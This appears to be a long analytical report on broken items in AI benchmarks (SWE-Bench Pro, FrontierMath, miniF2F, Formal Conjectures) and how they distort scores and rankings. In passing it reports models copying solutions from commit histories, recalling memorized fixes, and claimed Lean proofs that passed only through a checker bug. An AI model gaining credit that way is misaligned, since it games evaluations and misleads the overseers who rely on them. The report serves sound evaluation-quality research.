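Memorization makes the flawed tests more harmful. A task that requires an unstated function name is nearly impossible for a model that reasons from the issue, but easy for one that has memorized the original fix. Removing the 82 tasks would not have stopped models from recalling memorized solutions to the others. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

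### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The best score on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the company's recommendation of the benchmark.

The audit began with an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these 286 in two ways:

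- **Agents with a human decision.** AI agents explored each task's code, ran its tests and studied the failed attempts. After several independent runs, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark).
- **Engineers.** Five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own opinion from the issue, tests and reference solution before reading the filter's analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

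Both reviews sorted the faults into four main kinds. Overly strict tests require details that the instructions do not specify. Underspecified instructions omit a requirement that the tests check and that a programmer could not reasonably infer. Misleading instructions point to the wrong behavior. These three faults cause correct work to fail. The fourth kind, low-coverage tests, lets incomplete work pass.

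The engineers agreed with 74% of the categories that the agent review assigned. They disagreed most over low-coverage tests, which the engineers identified as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. The agent review may therefore have missed many of the flaws that raise scores.

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the 30% leaves out any flaws the filter missed. If 5% of those tasks were broken, the 30% would rise by 3 percentage points. Reviewing a random sample of the 445 would have given a direct estimate of how many were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which rated 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguous instructions or narrow tests.

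Models can still pass some of the tasks judged broken. Excluding tasks whose main fault was low-coverage tests, the agent review found 170 broken tasks and the engineers found 180. If no model could pass any of these, the highest possible score would be about 75–77%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 26 of them. It may have guessed what the tests required, or it may have had access to the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

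OpenAI says these flaws matter for safety because benchmark results inform decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. Flawed tests can misrepresent the evidence that a model is safe to deploy. Tests that reject correct work are the more worrying kind, because they can make a model with dangerous abilities look less capable than it is. The Center for AI Safety also relied on SWE-Bench Pro. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the nonprofit had moved its public dashboard to the benchmark to inform discussions of AI safety.

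### An agent that audits benchmarks

Having five or six engineers read every doubtful task is expensive. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, an AI agent designed to do much of this work. It downloads a benchmark and lists each task's files, such as the instructions, tests and reference solution. A second agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, then inspects the files and compares the instructions with what the tests accept. For each fault it finds, it names the files that support its claim, explains the likely effect and suggests a fix.

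The faults fall into three categories, all of which occur in Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks:

- **Instructions.** One task forbade reformatting a web page, but its tests compared the result with a reformatted version.
- **Environment.** Another task depended on a YouTube video that could disappear at any time.
- **Evaluation.** A third had tests that rejected a valid way of building a program.

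To rate a fault's severity, the agent imagines giving only the instructions to five experienced developers and asks whether most would write a solution that passes the tests. A fault is minor if a developer could work out what the tests require with some effort, for example by reading documentation. It is major if even an expert could not work out the missing information, or if the tests check something other than the stated task. Difficulty does not count as a fault if the task is clear.

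Wang and colleagues ran the agent on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. Major faults were least common in mathematics (13.2%) and most common in safety benchmarks (42.2%). In Humanity's Last Exam, the agent found major faults in 137 (27%) of the 500 questions it checked. This is close to the 26% of text-only questions whose problem or answer seems to have changed in HLE-Verified.

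Human reviewers checked 56 of the major findings, drawn from 12 prominent benchmarks. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If these rates held for all the major findings, the share of tasks with a real major fault would be about 19–23% instead of 25.7%, not counting faults the agent missed.

Terminal-Bench 2 allows a rough estimate of how many faults the agent misses, because its maintainers had independently proposed fixes for 21 faults that could mislead a model. The agent found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. It also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers had not changed. Reviewers checked 11 findings in these tasks and fully confirmed 8.

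On the two SWE-bench sets, the agent found fewer major faults than OpenAI's reviewers did:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Broken or flawed, OpenAI | Major fault, Wang and colleagues | Any fault, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | at least 82 (16.4%) | 21 (4.2%) | 57 (11.4%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 200 or 249 (27.4% or 34.1%) | 85 (11.6%) | 227 (31.1%) |

Part of the gap probably comes from the severity scale, since a developer can sometimes work out an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. The agent also had less evidence, because these counts come from its static mode, which uses only the task files. Its other mode also uses records of models attempting the task. With these records, the share of tasks in which the agent found a major fault rose by an average of 8.5 percentage points across eight benchmarks. Reviewers fully confirmed 23 of 25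 major findings from this mode on SWE-bench Verified.

Removing the flagged tasks raised the average score by 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2. The top three systems on SWE-bench Verified kept their places, but one system rose from 15th to 7th and another fell from 5th to 13th. These changes in rank overstate the differences between systems, because only 0.8 points, or about three tasks, separated 4th place from 15th after the removal. When the agent removed only tasks with major faults, scores rose by about 5 points and most systems moved by no more than two places.

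Some of the increase may come from bias, because an agent that reads failed attempts may look harder for faults in the tasks that models failed. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that the agent also flagged a substantial number of tasks that models had passed. Model failures alone therefore don't explain the flags, but the check doesn't measure how much of the increase comes from bias.

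The static audit costs about $0.60 per task, less than a tenth of what FormalMATH's expert review cost per statement. At that price, a benchmark's makers can afford to repeat it whenever a better auditing model appears.

### Formal statements of open problems

Formal statements of open problems are especially hard to validate because nobody has a proof to test them against. *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of such statements, relies on continual correction. People review every contribution, and the maintainers also regularly run Google DeepMind's prover, AlphaProof, on the collection to look for proofs and disproofs. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the results mostly reveal misformalizations.

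*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* reports that by October 2, 2026, the collection had 3,604 statements and had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations. That is about one fix for every seven statements, but not an error rate, because one statement can need several fixes and one fix can cover several statements. The project's own figures are 7,559 statements and 291 fixed misformalizations, but they use a different count that includes thousands of simple test statements.

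A prover's solution can also reveal that a problem is easier than intended. In November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Harmonic's prover Aristotle the collection's statement of Erdős Problem 124, and Aristotle proved it within hours. In the Lean Zulip thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, explained that Erdős had posed two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one, which was about as hard as a competition problem.

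The problem starts with different whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(dᵢ − 1) add up to at least 1. An example is 3, 4 and 7, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these numbers, using each power at most once. In the easier version, the powers include dᵢ⁰ = 1. The proof is short:

1. List all the powers in increasing order, with a separate 1 for each dᵢ. For 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27.
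2. Take any power a in the list that is greater than 1. By the formula for a geometric series, the powers of dᵢ below a add up to at least (a − 1)/(dᵢ − 1).
3. Add these sums for all the dᵢ. Because the fractions 1/(dᵢ − 1) add up to at least 1, the powers below a add up to at least a − 1.
4. So each number in the list is at most 1 more than the sum of the numbers before it. By a known result called Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is then a sum of numbers in the list.

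The harder version excludes small powers, including 1, and requires that the dᵢ have no common factor. Without the 1s, the list for 3, 4 and 7 begins 3, 4, 7, 9. Its first number is too large for Brown's criterion, so the proof fails.

The weakness in this case was already in the source, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misformalization. Bloom confirmed that the formal statement matched a question in two problem collections that Erdős published in 1997. The harder version is in a 1996 paper that Erdős wrote with three others. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis. The translation into Lean also added an unintended assumption, but Aristotle's proof did not use it. Comparing the Lean code with the 1997 question would have revealed the added assumption,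 but finding the missing hypothesis required the 1996 paper.

### What a surprisingly short proof suggests

On Lean Zulip, Kevin Buzzard noted how short the proof was and wanted someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement. He argued that most interesting problems are unlikely to have very short solutions, citing a theorem of logic that some statements have only extremely long proofs. James Hanson objected that this theorem concerns artificial statements and does not rule out short proofs of interesting ones, but he still thought it reasonable to guess that someone had written the statement down wrong.

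A short proof of an open-problem statement is a good reason to recheck the statement, but not to reject it. Hanson is right about the theorem, but the case for rechecking doesn't depend on it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements are weaker than intended, and a prover finds short proofs for 30% of those but only 1% of the other 900. About three-quarters of the short proofs (30 of 39) would then be for weakened statements. The other nine would be real solutions, perhaps to problems that nobody had seriously tried.

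Another Erdős problem had a trivial solution. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) concerns how far a + b can exceed n if a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!. If a = n, both products are n!b!, so the divisibility holds for every b and a + b can exceed n by any amount. The question is interesting only with a condition that excludes such choices.

Whenever someone proves an open conjecture in *Formal Conjectures*, the maintainers inspect its statement by hand. A carefully checked statement can then serve as a reference for later proofs. When OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time, its Lean proof used the collection's existing statement and changed only the imports, labels and notation.

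### Correcting, removing or retiring items

Once maintainers have confirmed a fault, they can correct the item, remove it or retire the whole benchmark. Correcting an item preserves the benchmark's coverage, but old results for it no longer apply because the problem has changed. Removing an item loses some coverage, but anyone with per-item results can recalculate the old scores without rerunning the models. Retirement makes sense when flaws are widespread or when models have memorized the answers, as with SWE-bench Verified.

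When a benchmark is corrected, researchers only need to rerun older provers on the items that changed. Suppose a prover solved 70 of 100 items, including 3 of the 8 that were later corrected. Its 67 successes on the other 92 items still count, so it only has to attempt the 8 corrected ones. If the prover is no longer available, researchers can compare it with newer ones on the 92 unchanged items. Both approaches require the results for each item, not only the total.

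*Formal Conjectures* gives its benchmark releases names such as `bench-v1-lean4.27.0`, where `v1` identifies a fixed set of problems and `lean4.27.0` gives the Lean version, which also determines the matching version of Mathlib. The maintainers never edit a released version, and put corrections in the next one instead. When Lean changes, they can release the same problems for the new version under a separate name.

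The drawback of freezing a version is that known errors stay in it. The audit of 100 frozen statements found 14 unfaithful ones. Four of these were unprovable, so the highest possible score on the 100 statements is 96%. Another three were weaker than intended, and the other seven differed slightly from the originals but were at least as hard. Publishing a list of such errors with the frozen version lets readers interpret older scores while the benchmark stays unchanged.

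A new version of Mathlib can change an item's difficulty without changing its text, because a new library theorem may prove most of the item. But keeping an old version of Lean can preserve bugs. Before version 4.20.0, a tactic called `apply?` could fill a gap in a proof with a placeholder, and in some cases a second error stopped Lean before it gave the usual warning. Lean then reported no error, although the kernel had never checked the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, including one for miniF2F. When someone finds such a bug, evaluators should recheck the old proofs with a fixed version of Lean, which takes much less compute than rerunning the prover.

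### The many versions of miniF2F

Without a shared system of versions, separate teams made their own copies and corrections of miniF2F after its original release. These include the version used in "Draft, Sketch, and Prove", a Lean 4 translation maintained by Kaiyu Yang, the test set released with Kimina-Prover, Harmonic's version, and the corrected miniF2F-v2. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that papers often do not specify the version used.

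Sometimes two versions contain different problems under the same name. For a 1962 olympiad problem, the version from Draft, Sketch, and Prove assumes that

√(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2

and asks for a proof that −1 ≤ x < 1 − √31/8. Harmonic's version takes the square root of the whole left side before comparing it with 1/2, and its upper limit is 1 − √127/32. Both statements are true, but they are different theorems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list this pair as an example of a missing condition and overlook the larger difference.

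Harmonic also split its problems into training, validation and test sets differently from the original benchmark, and another developer redistributed Harmonic's statements with the original split. If a team trained a prover on one version's training set and tested it on the other's test set, the prover could already have seen some of the test problems.

Even a link to the right repository may not identify which copy of a benchmark a paper used. The November 2023 copy of Yang's Lean 4 translation of miniF2F had five false statements among its 488 problems, so no prover could score above 99.0% on it. Those false statements were gone in a later copy. *Formal Conjectures* reports that provers now routinely solve over 99% of miniF2F, so the choice of copy can matter more than the remaining differences between the best provers. To identify the copy, a paper has to give the commit, the code that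 marks a particular saved state of a repository.

### Standards for a release

Ammanamanchi and colleagues propose six standards for new Lean benchmarks:

- Write unsolved statements with `proof_wanted` instead of `sorry`.
- Turn off `autoImplicit`.
- Run basic checks for Lean's arithmetic hazards.
- Do not include axioms in the problem files.
- State which versions of Lean and Mathlib the benchmark is for.
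- Check that each statement includes every requirement of its source and not only the main claim.

Most of these take little work, and the first two take almost none. But Ammanamanchi and colleagues overstate what `proof_wanted` does when they claim it prevents the use of `native_decide`, a tactic that trusts Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. The command only affects the file with the unsolved statement. A prover still has to submit an ordinary theorem with a proof, and that proof could use `native_decide`. The evaluation software therefore has to check which axioms each submitted proof relies on, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend elsewhere.

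The six standards also don't cover what should happen when someone finds an error after release. Experience with SWE-bench, *Formal Conjectures* and miniF2F suggests that maintainers should give every corrected release a new version number, keep the old versions available, and publish a list of known faults with the evidence for each. It also suggests that evaluators should name the exact version they used and publish the result for every item, along with the model's proofs or code. Wang and colleagues publish the evidence for all their findings partly because someone could otherwise raise a model's score by removing only the flagged tasks that it failed.

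## How flawed items change a model's score

The effect of a flawed item on a model's score depends on how often the model passes it. Suppose a share u of a Lean benchmark's items are unprovable and a share w are weakened, so the remaining 1 − u − w are valid. A prover solves a share p of the valid items, a share q of the weakened ones and, if the checking is sound, none of the unprovable ones. Its measured score S is

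S = (1 − u − w)p + wq.

Here w also includes vacuous items. The quantity the benchmark is meant to measure is p, and rearranging the formula gives the error:

S − p = w(q − p) − up.

The term w(q − p) is the extra credit from weakened items, and u × p is the credit lost to unprovable ones. If a prover has p = 0.6 and q = 0.9 on a benchmark where 5% of the items are unprovable and 10% are weakened, the valid items contribute 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51 and the weakened ones 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09, so S is 0.60. This equals p even though 15% of the items are flawed, because the extra credit and the lost credit are both 0.03.

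This is a coincidence that holds for one prover. The same benchmark gives other provers wrong scores, as these invented but plausible values of q show:

| Valid items solved (p) | Weakened items solved (q) | Measured score (S) | Error in points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 60% | 23.0% | +3.0 |
| 60% | 90% | 60.0% | 0 |
| 90% | 98% | 86.3% | −3.7 |
| 98% | 100% | 93.3% | −4.7 |

Weakened items raise a weak prover's score most, because a strong prover would have solved most of them without the weakening. A strong prover also loses nearly a full mark for each unprovable item. As a result, the measured improvement from the first row to the last is about 70 points, while the real improvement is 78.

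Unprovable items distort a strong prover's measured failures even more than its score. If 5% of the items are unprovable and none are weakened, a prover that solves 98% of the valid items scores 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1%. It fails 6.9% of the benchmark, and flawed items account for 5 of those 6.9 points (about 72%). A researcher who studied its failures to find out what it cannot do would mostly be studying mistakes in the benchmark. Progress would also look slower than it is. When a prover improves from 90% to 98% on valid items, its failure rate on those items falls from 10% to 2%, but its failure rate on the whole benchmark falls only from 14.5% to 6.9%.

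An audit can estimate u and w, but q is usually unknown. It can't exceed 1, and it should be at least p, since a prover should do at least as well on weakened items as on valid ones. Setting q to 1 gives the lower bound on p, (S − w)/(1 − u − w), and setting q to p gives the upper bound, S/(1 − u). In the audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*, 4 were unprovable and 3 were weaker than intended. If a prover solved 90 of the 100, its true rate on the valid statements would be between 93.5% and 93.8%. But if it solved only 3, the rate could be anything from 0 to 3.1%, because all three successes might be on the weakened statements.

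### Correcting items and running the provers again

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested the effect of unprovable items. They chose 20 problems that their checkers had proved faulty, drawn from four benchmarks, and corrected the statements by hand. They then ran DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals. On the corrected versions, DeepSeek-Prover solved 3 and Kimina-Prover solved 2.

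The scores of zero were certain in advance because the original statements had no proofs. The useful result is the solve rate after correction, which is the average credit the prover lost on each unprovable item. With only 20 items, DeepSeek's 15% is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 38%, and Kimina's 10% with a true rate from 1% to 32%.

Both provers date from 2025 and are small by current standards. If 5% of a benchmark's items are unprovable, they lower the score of a prover that solves 15% of corrected items by less than one point, and the score of one that solves 98% by almost five. So although the test confirms that unprovable items lower scores, it probably understates the effect on today's best provers.

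The opposite effect appears in ProofNet, whose human-corrected version is called ProofNet#. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the provers they tested had lower pass rates on the repaired versions of weakened ProofNet statements than on the originals. The formula predicts this drop. If a tenth of a benchmark is weakened and repair lowers a prover's success rate on those items from 90% to 60%, its overall score falls by 3 points.

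These two tests used different items, so they do not show which effect is larger in any one benchmark. Finding out would require auditing a whole benchmark and comparing the same provers' results before and after. The closest test to this used a benchmark whose problems require answers instead of proofs.

### FrontierMath before its audit

FrontierMath is a set of original, unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) wrote that more than 60 mathematicians created the problems, which typically take specialists hours or days to solve. Each answer is an exact integer or an object such as a matrix, and a program compares it with the known solution. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to advanced graduate ones, and Tier 4, added later, contains research-level problems.

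The answers are deliberately hard to guess. Anyone who skips the mathematics has less than a 1% chance of success, so lucky guesses rarely affect scores. This also makes a problem with a wrong answer key much like a false Lean statement, because a model that reasons correctly will almost never give the keyed answer.

Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch then commissioned second reviews of a random subsample and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this with the error rates of other major benchmarks and promised more reviews and larger rewards for reporting errors.

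A year later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) put the original error rate at 7%, counting fatal ambiguities in the problem, mistakes in the answer key and faults in the checking program. Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious figure.

Epoch did that analysis to find out how many problems were too hard for the models of the time. It pooled 127 runs of various models on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. Of these problems, 165 (57%) had been solved in at least one run, and Epoch estimated that unlimited further runs would raise this to at most 70%. After setting aside 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for those models.

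Epoch chose ten problems that no run had solved and had GPT-5 attempt each one another 100 times. GPT-5 solved none of them. The problems may be too hard for GPT-5, but wrong answer keys would explain the result equally well.

### The audit and version 2

In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a full human review. It released the corrected benchmark on June 12, with these changes according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*:

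| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The share of problems counted as flawed rose from about a third in May to 42% in June, after humans reviewed the AI's list, possibly because the later figure includes less serious errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and does not divide them into ambiguities, wrong answer keys and faulty checking.

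The second reviewers must have missed most of the errors, unless the problems in the early version were much better than those added later. Bad luck in sampling cannot explain the early estimate of 1 in 20. If 42% of the problems are flawed and reviewers notice every flaw, only about one in 3,500 random samples of 20 problems would contain at most one flawed problem. If the early version was typical, the second reviewers caught about one error in eight. When a solution takes days to work out, a reviewer can easily check that the method is sound without redoing the calculation that produces the final number, and so miss an error in it.

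The audit also changes how to interpret Epoch's 2025 ceiling. Ten of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 are public, so between 118 and 128 of the 290 private ones were flawed and between 162 and 172 were sound. Models had already solved 165 of the private problems, which would be nearly every sound one if they could not pass the flawed ones.

Models probably didn't fail every flawed problem, since a model can sometimes guess what a problem's author meant or give the same wrong answer as the answer key. But even if models had passed a third of the flawed problems, about two-thirds of the 125 unsolved ones would have been flawed, and most of the apparent limit on the models' ability would have come from errors in the benchmark.

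The same analysis mentioned a forecast that models would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. At most 59% of the private problems in version 1 were sound, so models could have reached 70% on that version only by passing many flawed problems.

### Separating repairs from removals

Epoch reported that every model scored higher on version 2 of FrontierMath. According to its newsletter, Claude Fable 5, then the leader, scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Before the audit, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* had reported 50% and 38% on the same tiers for GPT-5.4 Pro. Because these are different models, the gap in scores reflects both real progress and the corrections.

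The formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the 37-point gap was due to the corrections. If GPT-5.4 Pro passed no flawed problems in Tiers 1–3, its 145 successes were all among the 162 to 172 sound ones, a rate of 84–90%, which matches Fable 5's score on the corrected set. If it instead passed a fifth of the flawed problems, its rate on the sound ones was about 72%. So real progress between the two models could account for anywhere from almost none of the gap to about 15 points of it.

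Better evidence would come from running one model on both versions. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consulting firm that collected figures from several outlets, lists two such cases for Tier 4. One is the AI co-mathematician, a research system from Google, and the other is GPT-5.5 at a high-effort setting. Version 1 had 48 private Tier 4 problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes, and version 2 has 41. Between 29 and 31 of the original 48 were sound, which gives the predictions in the third column:

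| System | Score on version 1 | Predicted rate on sound problems | Score on version 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI co-mathematician | 48% | 74–79% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35% | 55–59% | 72.5% |

The predictions assume that the systems passed no flawed problems on version 1 and that the repaired problems are as hard as the others. The prediction is right for the co-mathematician.

Its rise can also be divided between removals and repairs. It solved 23 of the 48 original problems and 31 of the 41 in version 2. If it had failed all seven of the removed problems, dropping them would have raised its score from 23/48 (48%) to 23/41 (56%). The other 20 points would have come from eight additional successes, which repairs could easily explain because Epoch corrected 12 problems in this tier. If the system had passed some of the removed problems, removal would have contributed less, so at least 70% of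 the 28-point rise came from repairs or from differences between the two runs.

The corrections probably cannot fully explain GPT-5.5's rise. It solved 17 of the original 48 problems and about 30 of the 41 in version 2, a gain of 12 or 13. To produce that gain through corrections alone, all 12 corrected problems would have had to turn from failures into successes, with no losses elsewhere. Chance differences between runs probably contributed, and changes in settings may have too. In Epoch's 2025 experiment, GPT-5 solved 29% of Tiers 1–3 in one run but 35% in at least one of two runs, so its successes varied between runs. Raising its limit on tokens (the units of text a model processes) tenfold had increased its score from 25% to 29%. With only 41 problems, GPT-5.5's new score has a standard error of about 7 points. Digital Applied attributes most of the 37-point rise to the corrections, but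 the formula predicts a rise of only 19 to 23 points.

In Tiers 1–3, removing problems hardly changes the score. Dropping five problems that GPT-5.4 Pro had failed would raise its 50% score by less than one percentage point, while repairing 123 problems could raise it by dozens of points.

Technical failures can lower a score in the same way as unprovable items. When Epoch ran Gemini 3 Pro on version 1, the connection to the model kept failing on 10 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, and Epoch marked these as incorrect after at least ten retries each. Excluding them would raise the model's score from 38% to about 39%. On Tier 4, 3 of its 48 answers were lost in the same way. The model would score higher on a rerun without such failures, even if the problems were unchanged.

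### Audits that start from a model's failures

An audit can push scores too high if it covers only the problems that models fail. In the earlier example, 5% of the benchmark's items were unprovable and 10% were weakened, and a prover's score of 60% happened to be right. If an auditor reads only the prover's failures and repairs all the unprovable items, and the prover then solves 60% of the repaired items, its score rises to 63%. This new score is too high because the weakened items that the prover passed are still in the benchmark.

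According to its notices, Epoch reviewed the whole benchmark, not only the problems models failed. But AI helped with the review and may have biased some corrected answer keys toward models' answers, which is also a risk in HLE-Verified. Models would then score unusually well on the repaired problems.

The two Tier 4 cases differ on this point. The co-mathematician seems to have solved the repaired problems about as often as the other problems, which is what unbiased repairs would produce. GPT-5.5 seems to have solved almost all of the repaired problems, but chance or different settings could have caused that. Per-problem results from the same model and settings would help settle the question, especially if the model had no part in the audit.

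Two corrections that Epoch made in January 2026 show that the method of rescoring also affects scores. One Tier 4 problem had a faulty grading program, so Epoch regraded the answers it already had and found that five OpenAI models had been right. Another Tier 4 problem was misstated, so the old answers couldn't be reused. Epoch reran it only for models that had scored above 10% on the tier, and two of them solved the corrected version. One problem is worth about 2 percentage points on a set of 48, and the weaker models had no chance to earn them. They would probably have failed anyway, but Epoch would have had to rerun them to be sure.

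FrontierMath's answers are hard to reach without the intended work, but it is still possible. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of that work. The problem and its answer key may both be correct, but the model could pass with less than the author intended, as with a weakened item.

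### Interpreting very high and very low scores

Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 by solving 36 of the 41 private problems in version 2. At most 31 of the 48 private problems in version 1 were sound, so to score 88% there it would have had to pass at least 11 flawed ones. Only the five problems it failed in version 2 can still have wrong answer keys, unless it gave the same wrong answer as the key on some of the others.

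Memorization could also raise a model's score. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in version 1. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of those 28, compared with 55% of the 20 that Epoch withheld. Some models still have plenty of room to improve on Tier 4. Qwen3.8-max scored 46% on version 2 in August 2026, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark scores.

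*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Epoch AI's newer benchmark, consists of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean on a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the four other systems solved none. An earlier project had formalized 50 of the problems. AI formalized the other 18, and Epoch AI warns that errors may remain while it seeks more expert review.

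With so few successes, a single faulty statement would matter a great deal. Allowing disproofs also changes the formula, because a system can then earn credit for a statement that is false by mistake if it finds a counterexample, without solving the intended open problem. These statements would then usually raise scores, as weakened ones do. If the 68 statements had the same error rates as the *Formal Conjectures* sample, about five would be false by mistake or too weak.

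The low scores are some evidence that few of the statements have easy flaws, because a system as strong as GPT-6 Astra would probably have exploited most of them, and it resolved only two statements in all. Comparing those two Lean statements with Erdős's questions would show whether the 3% score reflects solutions to the intended problems.

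## How flawed items change comparisons between models

A benchmark can give every model the wrong score and still put the models in the right order. To see when this happens, apply the score formula to two provers. Prover 1 solves a share p₁ of the valid items and q₁ of the weakened ones, and prover 2 solves p₂ and q₂. The measured gap between them is

S₁ − S₂ = (1 − u − w)(p₁ − p₂) + w(q₁ − q₂).

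Unprovable items affect only the factor 1 − u − w. If 5% of the items are unprovable and none are weakened, a true lead of 10 points appears as 9.5, and the order stays the same. The evidence for the lead is also unaffected, because it consists of the items that only one prover solves, and neither prover solves an unprovable item. But the ratio between the provers' failure rates does change. If two provers fail 2% and 4% of the valid items, they fail 6.9% and 8.8% of the whole benchmark, so the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.3.

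Weakened items can reverse the order of two provers. Suppose 10% of the items are weakened, none are unprovable, and prover 1 has a true lead of 2 points. The valid items add 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points to its measured lead. Prover 2 comes out ahead only if it leads by more than 1.8 / 0.1 = 18 points on the weakened items. This is unlikely for two provers of similar ability, and impossible if prover 1 solves at least 82% of the weakened items. More often, both provers solve nearly all the weakened items, which then shrink the gap much as unprovable items do.

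Reversals become easier as the weakened share grows. To reverse the ranking, prover 2's lead on the weakened items has to exceed prover 1's true lead multiplied by (1 − u − w)/w. This multiplier is 9 in the example above, but only 1.7 if 35% of the items are weakened and 5% are unprovable, which were roughly the shares in the original miniF2F test set. A lead of 3.5 points on the weakened items would then reverse the ranking despite a true lead of 2 points.

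### What the miniF2F corrections changed

Ospanov and colleagues checked all 488 miniF2F problems and corrected more than 300 of the Lean statements. They found 16 unprovable statements, 13 of the 244 in the test set and 3 of the 244 in the validation set. One of them is the claim that if the cube root of a real number r and the reciprocal of that root add up to 3, then r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. This is true for ordinary cube roots, but in Mathlib a negative number raised to the power 1/3 equals half the cube root of its absolute value, so the claim fails for r = −(3 + √5)³. The assumption holds because (3 + √5)/2 + 2/(3 + √5) = 3, but r³ + 1/r³ is negative.

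Weakened statements were much more common. In the test set, Ospanov and colleagues classify 40 statements as "simplified" and 45 as "excessively simplified", meaning the goal changed significantly. These 85 statements are 35% of the test set, although some classifications are debatable. For example, one problem has an equation with three fractions, and the original Lean version assumed that the denominators were not zero. The new version removes these assumptions because the contestants were not given them. But writing a fraction already implies that its denominator is not zero, so the original was arguably faithful. The new version makes the prover deal with Lean's rule that 1/0 = 0, which no contestant had to do.

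The corrected benchmark, miniF2F-v2, comes in two versions:

- **Simplified (v2s)** corrects the errors and makes each formal statement match its informal one. It still supplies the answer when the original Lean statement did.
- **Competition (v2c)** restores the task that contestants faced. Multiple-choice problems list the options without marking the right one, and "find all" problems leave a blank for the answer.

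Ospanov and colleagues wrote a Lean proof for every problem, which rules out unprovable statements. But the blanks in v2c create a new way to weaken a problem. One task is to find all pairs of positive integers with x^(y²) = y^x. A prover could define the answer as "the set of pairs that satisfy the equation", which would make the theorem trivially true. The kernel would accept this, so someone has to check the answer as well as the proof.

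They gave the formal statements directly to five provers, with 32 attempts at each problem. These are the test-set results:

| Prover | Original | Simplified (v2s) | Competition (v2c) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Goedel-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |

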